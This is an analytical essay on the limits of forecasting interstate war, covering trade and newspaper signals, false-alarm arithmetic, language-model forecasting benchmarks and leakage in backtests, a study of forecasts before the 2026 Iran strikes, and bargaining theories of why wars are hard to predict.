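Grouping goods can also make a real surge easier to see. Suppose a government quietly buys 15 percent more of each of 25 medical products, and imports of each normally vary by 20 percent from month to month. The rise in any one product would not stand out. If the 25 are of similar value and vary independently, their total varies by only 4 percent, so the rise is almost four standard deviations. In practice, related goods rise and fall together, for example during an epidemic. If the correlation between any two of them is 0.3, the total varies by about 11 percent, and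 the rise is only 1.3 standard deviations.

Machine learning could help because there are many examples of normal trade to learn from, even though there are few examples of war. Suppose a better model of ordinary imports cuts the typical error (one standard deviation) for a group of goods from 12 to 8 percent. A 24 percent surge is then three standard deviations above the prediction instead of two. The forecaster can raise the threshold from two standard deviations to three and still flag the surge. If the errors follow a bell curve, false flags fall from 2.3 percent of readings to about 0.13 percent.

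Requiring two independent signals cuts false alarms much further. Suppose a forecaster watches 40 countries for a surge in fuel imports and for civilian ferries leaving their routes, and each signal appears falsely in 1 percent of months. Over 480 monthly readings a year, either signal alone would produce about five false alarms. If the two were independent, both would appear by chance in the same month only about once in 20 years. But a single cause, such as a large military exercise, can produce both. If ferries left their routes in 30 percent of the months with a false surge in fuel imports, requiring both signals would still leave about 1.4 false alarms a year.

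A forecaster who waits for both signals also misses more wars. If each signal appears before half of all wars, independently of the other, both appear before only a quarter. Even if every new interstate war began with one of the 40 countries, the forecaster would get one correct alarm about every eight years. About 73 percent of alarms would be right if the false signals were independent, but about 8 percent if they shared causes to the extent described. A forecaster therefore gains more from finding signals with separate causes than from a better algorithm for combining signals with the same cause.

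### Risk measured from newspapers

Newspapers cover almost every serious quarrel between states, and unlike detailed trade data, they go back more than a century. They also record how people understood events before anyone knew how they would end. In *Early warning signals for war in the news* (2014), Chadefaux used newspapers to build a weekly index of tension for 166 countries. He tested it on the wars within and between countries since the start of the twentieth century, using only information available at the time.

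He reported that he could predict the start of a war within the next few months with "up to 85% confidence". That is a best case, not the share of wars the index predicted or the average reliability of its warnings, so it doesn't show how many false alarms to expect. Even if the index flagged 85 percent of wars and gave no warning in 85 percent of peaceful years, only about 5 percent of its warnings would be right if wars began in 1 percent of years.

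The index outperformed earlier methods on both AUC and the Brier score. Chadefaux also found that warning signs appeared more than a year before wars between states, compared with six months before civil wars. That is much more lead time than insurance premiums or oil prices have given.

This seems to conflict with his later finding that bond investors underestimated the risk before wars, since investors read newspapers too. One possible explanation is that rising tension raises the odds of war enough to improve a forecast averaged over many wars, but war remains unlikely in any single case.

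Later projects such as ConflictForecast replaced simple measures of tension with the topics of millions of news articles. News improved forecasts most in countries with no recent violence, but most warnings there were still false alarms.

An index like this also depends on who is reporting. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) notes that GDELT, a large database of world news often used in this research, covers mainly English-language sources and misses most reporting in languages such as Hausa, Tigrinya and Burmese. A low reading for a remote border may therefore mean that few English-speaking journalists work there.

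### Language models against human forecasters

Language models have improved very quickly at forecasting events in general. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of the ten best forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters on Metaculus. The bots' average score per question, relative to the professionals', changed as follows:

| Season | Bots' score relative to professionals |
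|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The score depends on the ratio of the probabilities the two sides gave to what actually happened. With a gap of 20 points, the bots typically gave the right answer about a 57 percent chance where the professionals gave it 70 percent. A gap of 0.26 points is negligible, and if the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 93 percent of the time.

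In that comparison, four professionals still ranked above every bot individually, but professionals held six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The choice of bots also matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in late August in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. De Neufville, a forecaster, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He changed his mind, though he has also been working with a company that makes such systems. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that AI systems finished first and second, the first time a machine had won.

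The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, had still been clearly ahead in October 2025. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives their Brier score at that time as 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model listed. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the institute compared new models with human forecasts from 2024. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to Metaculus, where people and bots forecast the same events at the same time.

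These scores cover questions of every kind, including car deliveries and stock-market listings, so a tie overall could hide a difference on wars. Questions about new wars also barely affect the average while peace holds, because a forecaster who gives a 5 percent chance to a war that doesn't happen scores almost the same as one who gives 1 percent. If the war does happen, their scores differ greatly, but a contest may run for years without such a case.

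### Tests on armed conflict

Researchers have also tested language models on conflict alone, though mostly older models. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) asked GPT-4, a 2023 model, whether violence in five countries would escalate, decline, stay the same or remain absent over the next month. GPT-4 also estimated the number of deaths, which the researchers converted into one of the same four labels.

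| Country | Correct when GPT-4 chose a label | Correct when the label came from its death estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 27% | 73% |
| Sudan | 75% | 75% |
| Somalia | 17% | 83% |
| Israel | 41% | 46% |
| Iran | 47% | 75% |

The same model gave very different forecasts depending on how the researchers asked. Its good result for Sudan also means little, because its average precision across the four labels was 18.6 percent, exactly a quarter of its accuracy. A forecaster that gives the same label every month would produce that ratio.

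In a second experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4 recent data. The average error in its estimates of deaths fell from 218 to 94 for Israel and from 176 to 97 for Iran, but it rose for Somalia and hardly changed for Sudan and Ethiopia. Although the death estimates for Iran improved, the share of correct labels for the direction of violence, which were derived from those estimates, fell from 75 to 52 percent.

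*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* tests how well Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o predict whether deaths in each of 22 countries will exceed 130 percent of their recent level in the next 30 days. It compares them with a rule that always answers yes. The rule catches every escalation, so a model cannot beat it on that measure by predicting escalation in every troubled country.

### Why past wars make unfair tests

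Text from 2023 includes accounts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. If a researcher uses a language model trained on that text to forecast the invasion as of January 2022, the model may reproduce the outcome from its training data. This form of leakage is harder to remove because nobody can delete one war from a model's training.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 470 Metaculus questions and found that telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date does not keep later knowledge out of its forecasts. One reason, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), is that models cannot reliably judge which parts of their knowledge date from after the cutoff.

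*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several less obvious ways a test can give away its answers. One is the choice of questions. A widely used test set contained only questions whose answers were known by January 2024, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" A "no" could not have been confirmed by then, so the question's inclusion showed that the answer was yes. At least 3.8 percent of the questions in that set had a similar problem, as did at least 10 percent in another.

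Search engines can also leak later information into tests of forecasting systems. Many of these systems look up old news, but pages can change after publication while keeping their original date. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of a question about whether the ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break by 11 July 2025. A language model summarised the search results for this question in October 2025, and its summary revealed that the deadline had passed and that both sides had broken the ceasefire on its first day.

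A small leak can also distort a score badly. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as something that pulls the forecast part of the way towards the truth:

Leaked forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w is the strength of the leak, from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The leak multiplies the forecast's error by (1 − w), and so its Brier score by (1 − w)². Suppose a forecaster without the leak would have given a surprise attack a 7 percent chance, as Polymarket traders did on the eve of the strikes on Iran. If the attack happened, that forecast's Brier score is 0.93², or 0.86. A leak with w = 0.5 raises the forecast to 53.5 percent and cuts the score by three-quarters, to 0.22, whereas knowing the outcome would cut it to 0.

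Zhang and Stadie conclude that leakage inflates scores most for outcomes that surprised people at the time and later received heavy press coverage. Famous surprise attacks are both, so they are among the worst cases for a historical test.

Researchers often check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after the end of its training data. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on events after their training ended. Four still appeared to have leaks, because models legitimately know more about the months just after their training than about later ones. Comparing scores on old and new questions therefore can't prove leakage or rule it out.

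### Forecasting the 2026 war with Iran

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, avoided most of these problems by testing models on a war that began after their training had ended. They chose 11 moments from 27 February to 6 March 2026 and gave five models the news articles published up to each moment. The models then answered 42 questions whose answers could later be checked.

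The first question, dated the day before the attack, was whether the United States was likely to strike Iran directly. The second was whether it could put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action. The scores in the study imply these probabilities:

| Model | Strikes on Iran | Sanctions or diplomacy first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85% | 41% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 80% | 60% |
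| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 75% | 65% |

All five models correctly rated strikes as likely. But the two outcomes are nearly opposites, so each pair of figures should add up to roughly 100 percent, and they add up to between 126 and 140. Three of the models rated strikes as likely and also rated diplomacy as likely to come first. GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave weight to reports of progress at the Geneva talks, while Claude's answer was that the military build-up had made backing down too damaging for President Trump.

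The first question had no deadline, so the fairest comparison is with Polymarket, where traders a week before the attack put the chance of a strike by the end of the year at 75 percent. The models' forecasts were about as good as the market's and drew on similar public information, but the models' answers did not indicate when the attack would happen.

The models forecast the war's economic consequences better than its politics. Li and colleagues score each forecast as 1 minus its distance from the outcome. The average was 0.79 for questions about oil, gas and shipping, and 0.67 both for questions about the spread of the war and for those about Iran's leadership. On average, the models gave an 82 percent chance that Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments, which it had not done by the end of the study. Forecasting the start of a war requires political forecasting,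 where the models were weaker, because it depends on what leaders decide. The scoring method also rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70 percent chance, a forecaster who says 100 percent will score 0.70 on average, compared with 0.58 for one who says 70 percent.

Even with this careful design, later information may have leaked into the forecasts. A sample answer by Claude for 28 February refers to Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's new supreme leader, though the study dates his becoming leader to 3 March. Asked whether Iran would retaliate, Claude also cited Iranian missile strikes on American bases as having already happened. A news site may have updated an article without changing its date, a problem Paleka and colleagues warn about. Claude gave retaliation a 95 percent chance, the highest of the five, but the others gave 80 to 90 percent, so any leak probably made little difference to the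 overall result.

The study's larger limitation for forecasting is that Li and colleagues chose 27 February because war began the next day. They did not ask the models the same question about a build-up that ended peacefully, such as Russia's in spring 2021, although the models' training data would have covered that one. Their results therefore cannot show how often a forecast of 75 to 90 percent would be a false alarm.

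The fairest test is to record forecasts before the events, as Metaculus does. Interstate wars occur only about once every two years, so judging a model on wars alone would take decades. Forecasts of strikes, border clashes and ceasefires could be judged sooner, though success on those would only partly carry over to wars.

### Claims by companies

Some companies say their software predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The best-known claim concerns Rhombus Power, a Californian company that works for the US government. Press reports credited it with predicting the attack four months in advance with 80 percent certainty. That would put the forecast in late October 2021, more than a month before American officials described Russia's plans to reporters. The forecast reportedly went to an unnamed government customer, and the public learned of it only after the war had started.

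The claim may be true, but outsiders cannot check the forecast's date, wording or deadline. They also don't know what the software predicted about other crises, including the Russian build-up of spring 2021. Suppose a company gave an 80 percent chance of war in each of ten crises and one led to war. Its Brier score would be 0.58, far worse than the 0.10 from forecasting a zero chance every time, yet it could truthfully advertise the war it got right.

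Anyone can check the results of companies that enter public contests. Preseen, the company that de Neufville works with, came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, with forecasts that the site recorded before the outcomes were known. A company with secret customers could do something similar by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each forecast, a short code that hides the text but can later be used to prove that nobody has altered it. It would have to publish fingerprints for all its forecasts, because the fingerprint of a single success would show when that forecast was made but not whether the company had also raised false alarms.

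## Why some wars give no economic warning

Faster data and better models would help with late customs figures and frequent false alarms. But economic data would still give little or no warning if an attacker hid its preparations or launched a kind of attack that needs hardly any. Some political scientists also argue that war is partly unpredictable by nature, because governments that could foresee a war would usually make a deal to avoid it.

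### The bargaining argument

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational governments fight at all. Suppose two states dispute something worth $100, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and fighting would cost each $20. War is worth $30 on average to each side, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30, such as $50 each.

Fearon found two main reasons why such governments might still fight. One is that a government has private information and a reason to lie about it, as in the model of Martin and colleagues. The other is that neither side can make a binding promise about the future, as in the model of Bonfatti and O'Rourke.

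Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that private information makes wars hard to forecast. If both governments know something, such as the size of an army, they allow for it in what they demand and accept. Only something that one of them doesn't know can make the talks fail, and outsiders are unlikely to know it either. He compares this to share prices, which already reflect public information, so they move only on surprises. He thinks researchers can identify countries that might have a crisis, but can do little better than chance at predicting which crises will become wars.

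On this argument, a stockpile is most dangerous when the other side has missed it, and one that everyone can see may not lead to war. Suppose state A makes a single demand that state B can only accept or reject. A stockpile has cut B's cost of fighting to $10, so war is now worth $40 to B. If A has seen the stockpile in the customs figures, it will demand $60, and B has no reason to fight. If A has missed it and demands $65, B will fight.

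Gartzke's proof put the chance of war at 50 percent in any crisis that met his conditions. Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, showed that this was a mistake, because the proof left out A's own cost of fighting, which makes A more cautious. If A knows only that B's cost lies somewhere between zero and C, with every value equally likely, and A's own cost is less than C, the formula becomes:

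P(war) = 1/2 − A's cost / (2 × C)

If fighting would cost A $20 and C is $50, A's best demand is $65. B then fights if its own cost is below $15, which happens 30 percent of the time. If fighting would cost A $40 instead, A's best demand drops to $55 and the chance of war drops to 10 percent.

The correction gives economic data a larger possible role, because lost trade is part of the cost of fighting. But even a forecaster who knew the chance was 30 percent could not tell whether this particular B would fight. Coletta and Gartzke also warn that researchers can't measure governments' war costs well enough to know what share of crises should end in war, which makes the model hard to test.

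### Wars that outsiders saw coming

The Iraq war of 2003 is a difficult case for Gartzke's argument because newspaper readers could see it coming for months. Saletan's published estimates and the betting contracts on Saddam Hussein both pointed to war, but the two governments made no deal.

Private information explains part of this. Iraq no longer had the banned weapons that the United States accused it of hiding, but Saddam told American interrogators after his capture that he had not wanted Iran to know how weak Iraq was. He also seems to have doubted that American troops would go all the way to Baghdad. Mistrust mattered too, since the United States did not believe he would keep a promise to stay disarmed. The final American demand, on 17 March, was that he leave the country. The model treats each state as a single player, but a deal that spares a country from war may still ruin its leader.

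These explanations of the war do not make it unpredictable. Gartzke's conclusion depends on governments' beliefs being right on average. If leaders make predictable mistakes, an outsider may foresee a war that they do not. In *One without the Other?*, Gleditsch (2022) cites research suggesting that overconfidence makes negotiations more likely to fail. He also argues that even if chance decides how a crisis ends, forecasters can learn a lot about which pairs of states will have crises, because territorial disputes tend to recur.

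*Saving Human Lives* (2014) suggests that uncertainty before a conflict may be a warning sign, in addition to the rising tension that Chadefaux measured in newspapers. That would fit Gartzke's theory, in which war requires uncertainty. A measure of uncertainty could then identify dangerous crises, even if nobody could predict how each would end.

Gartzke also accepts that an observer with access to governments' private information might predict a war. American intelligence had intercepted Russian communications before the invasion of Ukraine, so its correct prediction of the invasion doesn't contradict him. Customs returns and freight rates are public, so his theory gives less reason to expect them to predict wars as successfully.

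His argument is weaker for wars that start because governments can't trust each other's promises. He asks why such wars would ever end, since the mistrust should last until one side can no longer fight. He concludes that they must be rare and very destructive. In one of the main replies, Powell (2006) looks for reasons to fight that remain when both sides are fully informed. A coming shift in power is one such reason, and economic data can sometimes show it, as with Japan's oil shortage in 1941. Even if such wars are rare, forecasters would most want warning of them because they are so destructive.

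### Hiding and faking preparations

Gartzke points out that a bluff works only if it looks like a real threat. A surprise attack also relies on deception, since the attacker must make its preparations look like something else.

Egypt disguised its preparations to attack Israel in October 1973 as routine military activity. It had called up reservists and sent them home about 20 times that year. In the spring, Israel responded to signs of an attack with an alert that cost millions of dollars, but no attack came. On 1 October, Egypt began another exercise near the Suez Canal. It sent some reservists home on 4 October, and its newspapers reported that officers could apply for leave to visit Mecca. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

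Before the 1973 war, an analyst who knew only that 20 Egyptian mobilisations had passed without a war would have estimated about a 5 percent chance that the next one was real. That estimate was reasonable, but it relied on a record that Egypt had created. Even a 5 percent chance might have justified another alert, since the war killed more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers. Israeli intelligence was slow to react partly because it believed that Egypt would not attack until it had better long-range aircraft and missiles.

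An attacker could disguise its economic preparations for war. It could buy through companies in other countries, spread its purchases over ten years, or take ferries off their routes every summer until nobody reacted. It could also learn what to hide from published lists of indicators, such as those for an attack on Taiwan. According to the research review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), Chadefaux considers this problem inherent to conflict, because governments conceal their intentions and adapt once they know what others are predicting.

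Hiding preparations for war has drawbacks, though. Reservists who are away from work 20 times a year produce less. Spreading out purchases to avoid notice requires planning years in advance. A government that hides its plans from its own central bank may leave its reserves exposed, as Russia may have done.

Some war preparations would do a government too much harm to fake often. China can hold ferry exercises every year, but freezing foreign investors' assets every year would drive those investors away. Forecasters should therefore give the most weight to steps that would badly hurt a government that was only pretending to prepare for war.

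A government that has already decided to attack often has a reason to hide its preparations, but one that hopes to win concessions by threatening war has a reason to show them. A very public build-up may therefore be weaker evidence of a coming attack than a smaller one that a government tries to conceal.

### What each kind of attack needs in advance

Air strikes can be almost invisible in economic data. Israel used about 200 aircraft in its first strikes on Iran in June 2025. If each needed 15 tonnes of fuel, including fuel from tanker aircraft, the first wave used about 3,000 tonnes, or 24,000 barrels, which is roughly a tenth of the oil Israel uses in a day.

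An invasion may use little fuel compared with what a large economy uses. If each of 175,000 soldiers needs 60 litres of fuel a day, a rough figure based on American operations in Iraq, the force needs about 66,000 barrels a day. That is less than 2 percent of Russia's normal oil consumption. National fuel figures would barely change, but outsiders could see the trains and lorries carrying the fuel to the border.

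The lead times below are rough judgements, based partly on the cases in earlier sections.

| Kind of attack | What the attacker must buy or move | Likely warning from economic or shipping data |
|---|---|---|
| Air or missile strikes from home bases | Very little, if weapons are already in store | None, or a day or two |
| Raid or seizure of a small island | A few ships or aircraft | A few days at most |
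| Air campaign far from home | Aircraft, warships and weapons from other regions | Weeks, mostly from prices that follow the news |
| Blockade | Ships, and stocks of food and fuel if others might retaliate | Days to months |
| Invasion across a land border | Troops, vehicles, fuel and field hospitals | Weeks to months, mostly from transport |
| Invasion across a defended sea | All of the above, plus large numbers of civilian ships | Months |

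The attacker's expectations matter as much as the kind of attack. A government that expects a quick victory has little reason to stockpile grain and gold. If it is wrong, a long war can begin without the preparations that forecasters expect to see before one.

Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 shows how little time there can be for preparation. Its military rulers had planned to invade later in the year, but on 26 March they decided to go ahead within days, and the troops landed on 2 April. The rulers had not expected Britain to fight for the islands. Britain froze Argentine assets in London the day after the landing. Monthly trade figures for March could not have appeared before the landing, so any signal in them would have come too late.

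But quick attacks usually follow a public quarrel. India's strikes on Pakistan in May 2025 came two weeks after the killings in Kashmir, so anyone reading the news knew that the risk had risen. Many such attacks end with too few deaths to count as an interstate war, but a forecaster can't assume that they will stay small. The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, found that sorting armed conflicts into types did not improve predictions of their severity and sometimes made the predictions worse.

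### Warnings that prevent a war

A correct warning can look like a false alarm if somebody acts on it and prevents the war. In October 1994 Iraq moved tens of thousands of troops towards Kuwait, which it had invaded four years earlier. The United States rushed forces to the Gulf, and Iraq pulled its troops back within weeks. Nobody can be sure whether Iraq would otherwise have invaded, but in a dataset of wars the warning counts as a false alarm because no war followed.

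Israel went on alert in the spring of 1973, but Egypt did not attack, and its president, Anwar Sadat, later said that he had not intended to attack then. If the alert in fact changed his mind, the warning was right. Israeli officials nevertheless saw the alert as a costly mistake, which made them less willing to mobilise in October.

Preventing wars can greatly lower a forecaster's measured precision. Suppose ten warnings go out, and war would follow four of them if nobody acted. If governments prevent half of those wars, only two occur, and measured precision is 20 percent instead of 40. A model trained on this record will underestimate its best signals.

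Responding to a warning can also make war more likely. In 1940 the United States restricted exports in response to Japan's fuel purchases, and a year later it imposed an embargo. These measures gave Japan a stronger reason to attack. In such cases, the warning looks more accurate in hindsight than it would have been if nobody had acted.

Parus Analytics lists effective policy responses, free will and natural disasters among the sources of forecasting error that no model can remove. The 2004 tsunami, for example, sharply reduced violence in the long conflict in Aceh, Indonesia.

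Successful prevention can't explain most of the false alarms in earlier sections, though forecasters could misuse it to excuse any false alarm. Goldstone and colleagues produced 233 of them by applying a model to past years, so no government had received those warnings, although some may have spotted the same dangers in other ways. Public warnings also don't always prevent war, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine showed.

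Gleditsch suggests making a separate forecast for each decision a government might take. A forecaster might say that the chance of an attack is 30 percent if an ally sends troops and 60 percent if it doesn't. Only the estimate for the choice the ally makes can be checked later, but officials can compare the two to see how much their decision might matter.

### How much accuracy to expect

Chadefaux (2017), in *Conflict forecasting and its limits*, asks whether forecasts fail because the models and data are poor or because some aspects of conflict will always be unpredictable. Cederman and Weidmann (2017), in *Predicting armed conflict*, attribute the failures to both. According to *Essay in Science on conflict prediction*, a summary from Weidmann's university, the University of Konstanz, they argue that world history is too complex and the data too limited for prediction to work outside a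 very narrow scope.

*Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* compared forecasts of civil war made in 2011 with what happened from 2010 to 2018. The forecasts were reasonably accurate, and better for major conflicts than minor ones, but missed some important regional changes. PRIO reports that some models in the first VIEWS competition predicted changes in the number of deaths better than a simple baseline. It concludes that useful signals exist months ahead, but that accuracy probably has a ceiling.

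Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025), in *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, found that models using only recent violence matched or beat more complex ones. Adding slow-changing facts about a country often contributed little or made the forecasts worse. This is discouraging for the use of economic data where fighting has already begun, but it is less relevant to a war between two countries at peace, where there is no recent violence for a simple model to use.

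Some conflicts seem unpredictable because organisations neglected the warning signs. *The promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting* discusses the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Many organisations paid little attention to the danger beforehand, and a later evaluation found that the United Nations had poorly developed systems for collecting and analysing information, despite ample evidence of what was coming.

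Other failures may come from how researchers train their models. *The geometry of conflict* explains that a model trained to minimise its average error gains little from predicting a rare outbreak and risks a large error if the prediction is wrong, so it learns to predict peace. The study suggests judging models on their errors where fighting is under way and, separately, giving them a large reward for predicting outbreaks elsewhere.
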